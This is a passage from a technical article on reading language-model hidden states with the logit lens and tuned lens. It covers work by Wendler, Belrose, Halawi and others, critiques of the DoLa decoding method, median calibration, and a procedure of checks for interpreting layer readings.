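The same study also illustrates a harder problem. In another task, Llama-2 was prompted to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent, "flower". Neither word gained noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

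Llama-2 may work out what "fleur" means before the halfway point, even if the logit lens doesn't show the answer in earlier layers. The early readings have an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the roughly 15 bits of a uniform distribution over the model's 32,000 tokens, so they don't strongly favor any token, whether a wrong answer or a frequent one. One would expect such readings if the state lacked the answer, but also if it held the answer in directions that the output matrix barely scores.

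Wendler and colleagues measured a state's "token energy" to find out how much of the state the lens can decode. They averaged the squared cosine between the state and every token's output vector, then divided by the average squared cosine between pairs of output vectors. In the 80-layer model, the square root of this ratio stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of what a state contains before layer 70 has little to do with the next token. They suggest that the first half of the network builds a better representation of the current token, for instance by joining words that the tokeniser has split.

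However, low token energy can't fully explain why the early layers are unreadable, because it is just as low in layers 41 to 70, where the readings are confident, with an entropy of only 1 or 2 bits. The small visible part of the state must favour a few particular tokens in those layers but not in the earlier ones.

The English readings in the middle layers should also be read with care. If the last layers add a similar push towards Chinese on all these prompts, the lens leaves out that push and shows the word in the language the state leans towards without it. That language is English, but this doesn't mean that the model writes an English answer and then translates it. Wendler and colleagues similarly think that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

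Finding the right answer with the logit lens is stronger evidence about what a layer encodes than failing to find it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, point out that if the lens gets the right answer from a layer, the layer must encode it along a direction that the model's own output step decodes. If a lens fails, the layer may still encode the answer in a form that lens can't read. For example, the R-lens found "Japan" at a much earlier layer than the Jacobian lens did. Describing the readings as an "evolution of belief", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does, makes it easy to forget this limitation, although that text adds that early readings may be noisy.

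Some researchers leave out the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers. It treats the readings as a sign of what the lens can decode, not as direct causal evidence.

### Shrinking drift

At most layers, the lens reading is closer to the final output than it was at the layer before. Part of this change can come from the model processing the text, and part from the hidden states shifting towards the form that the output step takes as input.

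*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the change in readings across layers to measure reasoning effort. For each generated token, the paper computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ, between every layer's reading and the final output. A token counts as a "deep-thinking token" if its reading comes close to the final output only in the last part of the network. The proportion of these tokens in a response is the measure of its reasoning effort.

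Drift alone can produce differences in this measure. Suppose the state at layer 0 of a 30-layer model already contains everything that distinguishes one context from another, and the later layers only add a constant. At layer 0, the lens's logit for some junk token is 6 too high, and each layer reduces the error by 0.2.

| | Correct token's final lead over the junk token | First layer where the lens ranks it on top |
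|---|---|---|
| Position A | 4 logits | 11 |
| Position B | 1 logit | 26 |

Position B seems to need 15 more layers than position A, but every layer does exactly the same thing at both. The lens's own error keeps the reading at B wrong for more layers because the scores of the leading tokens are closer there. A strict threshold on the divergence also places A before B.

The measure can still be useful. Predictions with close top candidates may often be the ones that warrant more computation, and the same drift affects every token in a model. Comparisons between models are riskier, because one model may drift more than another. A simple check is to fit the best constant correction to each layer's logits, then count how many tokens still settle late. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the marginal bias is large, this correction could change the count a lot.

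### Question difficulty in Pythia 12B

The logit lens can mislead badly about depth, as the full results of the question-difficulty test by Belrose and colleagues show. The test compares the layer at which the model's answer to a question settles, which they call the prediction depth, with the point in pretraining at which it settled. They located that point using 143 saved versions of the model. (The answer need not be correct.) The Spearman correlations for each task are as follows:

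| Task | Answer options | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Same for every question | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| SST-2 | Same for every question | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| QNLI | Same for every question | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI | Same for every question | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | Same for every question | 0.156 | 0.347 |
| PiQA | Different for each question | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| ARC-Easy | Different for each question | 0.577 | 0.500 |
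| ARC-Challenge | Different for each question | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ | Different for each question | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | Different for each question | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA | Different for each question | 0.498 | 0.277 |

A researcher who studied only QQP with the logit lens would conclude that Pythia 12B reaches its answers earliest on the questions it learned last. The tuned lens gives the opposite result on the same model and questions. The logit lens does better than the tuned lens on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande, but the difference is more than a few hundredths only on RTE.

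The second column, which is not part of the original results, suggests a source of the problem. The two lenses differ by less than 0.08 on five of the six tasks whose options change from question to question, but by at least 0.19 on four of the five tasks with fixed options. A constant preference for one token matters most when that token is always an option. If the early readings always favour "yes", every question the model finally answers "yes" appears to settle in the earliest layers, and every question it answers "no" appears to settle late. The prediction depth then mostly reflects which answer the model gave. If the model also settled on its "yes" answers later in training, the correlation would be negative. Belrose and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the RTE result shows that fixed options don't always put the logit lens at a disadvantage.

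### DoLa

Some methods go beyond interpreting early readings and use them to change what a model writes. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, try to make models more factual by subtracting an early layer's reading from the final one:

score(v) = log p(v) − log q(v)

Here p is the final distribution and q is the reading of an early layer M. The method, also called DoLa, keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. For each new token, it picks as M the candidate layer whose reading differs most from p. In the paper's example, the model must name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is about equally probable at all layers, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in later layers, so the subtraction favours "Olympia".

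Chuang and colleagues interpret a late change in the readings as the model adding factual knowledge. However, choosing the layer that differs most from the output can select the layer that the lens decodes worst. In LLaMA-7B, the layer that differed most was the embedding for 76% of ordinary tokens and 36% of tokens in names.

The embedding at one position depends only on the current token, so it can't contain a less informed guess at the answer to the question. Yet subtracting only the embedding layer's reading produces most of DoLa's improvement in LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model picked the single correct answer 25.6% of the time without DoLa, 31.6% with that subtraction alone, and 32.2% with the full method.

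If an early reading is nearly uniform, as in the first half of Llama-2, subtracting it has almost no effect on the ranking of tokens, because it changes every token's score by nearly the same amount. It can still bias a test that scores whole answers by adding up their token scores. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, subtracting a uniform reading adds ln 32,000, or about 10.4, to the score of each token in an answer, which favours longer answers.

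In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found that the original multiple-choice scores had a length problem of this kind, because Chuang and colleagues had not converted the differences back into probabilities. On a TruthfulQA measure of how much weight a model gives to true answers, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 0.41 to 0.64 with the original scoring but only to 0.52 with the conversion.

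DoLa was also tested on ten models from seven families, with the best settings found for each. LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B picked the correct TruthfulQA answer more often with DoLa than without it. None of the other eight improved, and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, whose score fell from 0.44 to 0.39. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the accurate continuation of a news story, LLaMA-7B gained 5 points and Pythia lost 3. The others changed by at most a point.

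To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues traced the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer provides little useful contrast. They conclude that DoLa wrongly assumes that factual knowledge develops gradually across layers. However, the layer where both probabilities rise might only be where the states become readable, for right and wrong answers alike, so the rise doesn't show that the knowledge arrives there.

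Tied embeddings cause a further difficulty. If the layer 0 reading echoes the current token, it gives that token a probability close to 1, and DoLa's subtraction would then penalise immediate repetition. Chuang and colleagues therefore left out layer 0 when they tested MPT-7B, a tied model. A widely used implementation likewise starts at layer 2 whenever a model of more than two layers ties its embeddings. Skipping these early layers is enough if the echo ends quickly, but in models such as Gemma-2-2B and BLOOM the remaining candidate layers can still echo the current token.

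The same implementation applies the output matrix to early states without the final normalisation. The length of a state then affects its reading, and a short state gives a nearly uniform distribution. Results from this code may not carry over to a standard logit lens.

### Median calibration

Halawi and colleagues found a simple way to remove a constant preference for one answer. They worked on classification tasks such as MRPC, where the model answers "True" or "False" to whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model they plotted tended to give "True" the higher probability whatever the right answer was. They therefore counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset, rather than above the other label's probability.

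For example, suppose a layer gives "True" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two questions where "True" is correct, and 0.7 and 0.6 on two where "False" is correct. "False" gets the remaining probability. Choosing the more probable label returns "True" every time and scores 50%. Calibration instead uses the median probability of "True", 0.75, as the threshold and gets all four right. With k labels, each label's threshold is the value it exceeds in one of every k cases.

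If the probabilities of two labels add up to 1, adding a constant to either logit leaves the calibrated score unchanged, because the order of the questions stays the same. This protection is weaker when the probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, because a junk token that receives more probability in some contexts than in others can still reorder the questions.

The correction matters most in early layers. Without it, GPT-J's accuracy there was much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline. A researcher who saw only the uncorrected results might have concluded that these layers held nothing relevant to the task.

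Calibration needs many questions, with the labels equally common, so it can't correct a single grid. It also ignores the size of the differences. A label whose probability moves between 0.00010 and 0.00011 counts as much as one that moves between 0.6 and 0.9, so a layer can have a good calibrated score even if its reading never ranks the label first.

### A procedure for checking a reading

Each of the following checks catches some of these errors and misses others.

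| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often the top token is the current token | An echo taken for a prediction | A word copied from earlier in the text |
| Compare with the unigram distribution | Frequent tokens taken for a guess about this text | Real information behind a strong bias towards rare tokens |
| Compare differences between matched prompts | A constant preference, including one that shrinks with depth | Information the lens can't see, and associations taken for answers |
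| Repeat with a second lens | A pattern that depends on one lens's assumptions | Errors that both lenses share |
| Change the hidden state and rerun the model | A reading that the model makes no use of | When the model worked out what the reading shows |

A count of current-token matches should leave out positions where the next token is the same as the current one. Also counting next-token matches, as Lys and colleagues did, shows whether the readings shift from repeating the current token to predicting the next one or to something unrelated.

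Comparison with the unigram distribution tests whether a layer's readings are closer to the final output than fixed token frequencies are. If they aren't, reading "the" at layer 2 is not evidence of a prediction specific to the text. A lens can also fail this test because it strongly favours rare tokens, even though the rest of its scores still vary sensibly with the context. A failure is therefore a reason to test the layer with matched prompts rather than give up on it.

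Comparing two matched prompts can show whether an early layer carries information that token bias hides. Suppose the layer gives "Paris" 1.0 and "Rome" 3.0 on "The capital of France is", and 0.2 and 3.4 on "The capital of Italy is". "Rome" wins both times, but its lead is 2.0 for France and 3.2 for Italy. Subtracting one lead from the other cancels any constant advantage for "Rome", as well as any error specific to the current token, since both prompts end in "is". The remaining 1.2 shows that the layer distinguishes the two prompts in the right direction. The cancellation is only approximate if the final normalisation divides the two states by very different numbers. The result doesn't prove that the model has looked up a capital, since the word "France" alone may raise the score of "Paris".

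Comparing the logit lens with a second lens can reveal a problem that neither result would show alone. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which proposed the guess-then-refine account, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave completely different results about frequent tokens in the same layer. The right second lens depends on the question. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because in their translation task it would have learned to turn an English intermediate state into Chinese. Agreement between lenses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all end with the model's own output matrix.

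**Intervention.** The usual method is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with the one from another prompt and measures how the output changes. *MicroLens* (2026) combines this with the previous check in a viewer that lets users read every cell of the grid with two lenses and edit it. Lens readings and patching results can disagree. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never ranks first at any layer.

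Patching a whole early state also swaps the current token's identity, so a change in the output shows that something in the state matters, but not that the lens reading is correct. A more specific test changes the state only along the direction that the lens associates with a token.

### The checks applied to GPT-J

Halawi and colleagues' main finding has been tested with something close to this full procedure. They gave models a series of worked examples with wrong labels, then a new question. They concluded that the middle layers favour the right answer and that later layers replace it by copying the wrong labels. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, average calibrated accuracy with wrong labels was 47.7% when they read the state after layer 16 and 37.4% at the output.

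An echo of the current token can't explain this, because the prompts end in phrases such as "The answer is:", where the current token is a colon, not a label. Median calibration corrects for constant preferences among the labels, which is the part of the unigram check that matters when only a few tokens compete.

On the matched prompts, which have the same kinds of questions with correctly labelled examples, accuracy was 64.0% after layer 16 and 65.5% at the output, so late layers don't generally lower it much. Accuracies with correct and incorrect examples were similar in the early layers and diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

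Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works badly. With wrong labels, accuracy on one task peaked at 40 to 45% at an early layer and then fell to chance. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is often wrong here, so training doesn't push it towards the right answer. This makes the early peak more convincing. But these are different models, so the result supports the general pattern, not the specific reading of GPT-J's layer 16.

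Halawi and colleagues intervened on GPT-J itself. When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, switching off only the attention heads in the late layers raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing those layers entirely. Switching off only the feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0%. They then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new question. Removing the five strongest closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, on average over 14 datasets, while removing five random heads hardly helped. They had chosen the five on a separate toy dataset, so the choice wasn't fitted to the results.

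This is good evidence that late attention heads copy the wrong labels. The evidence is weaker for Halawi and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-J doesn't encode whether the examples are correct until around layer 13. The readings don't differ before then, but they could also match if the early layers encoded a difference that the logit lens can't read. The label-copying heads are also rare in early layers, which fits the suggestion without proving it. One could test it by replacing the early states at the label positions in a wrongly labelled prompt with those from a correctly labelled one, and measuring how much of the lost accuracy returns. Because the labels differ between the two prompts, the test would also need a control that swaps labels without changing how many are correct.
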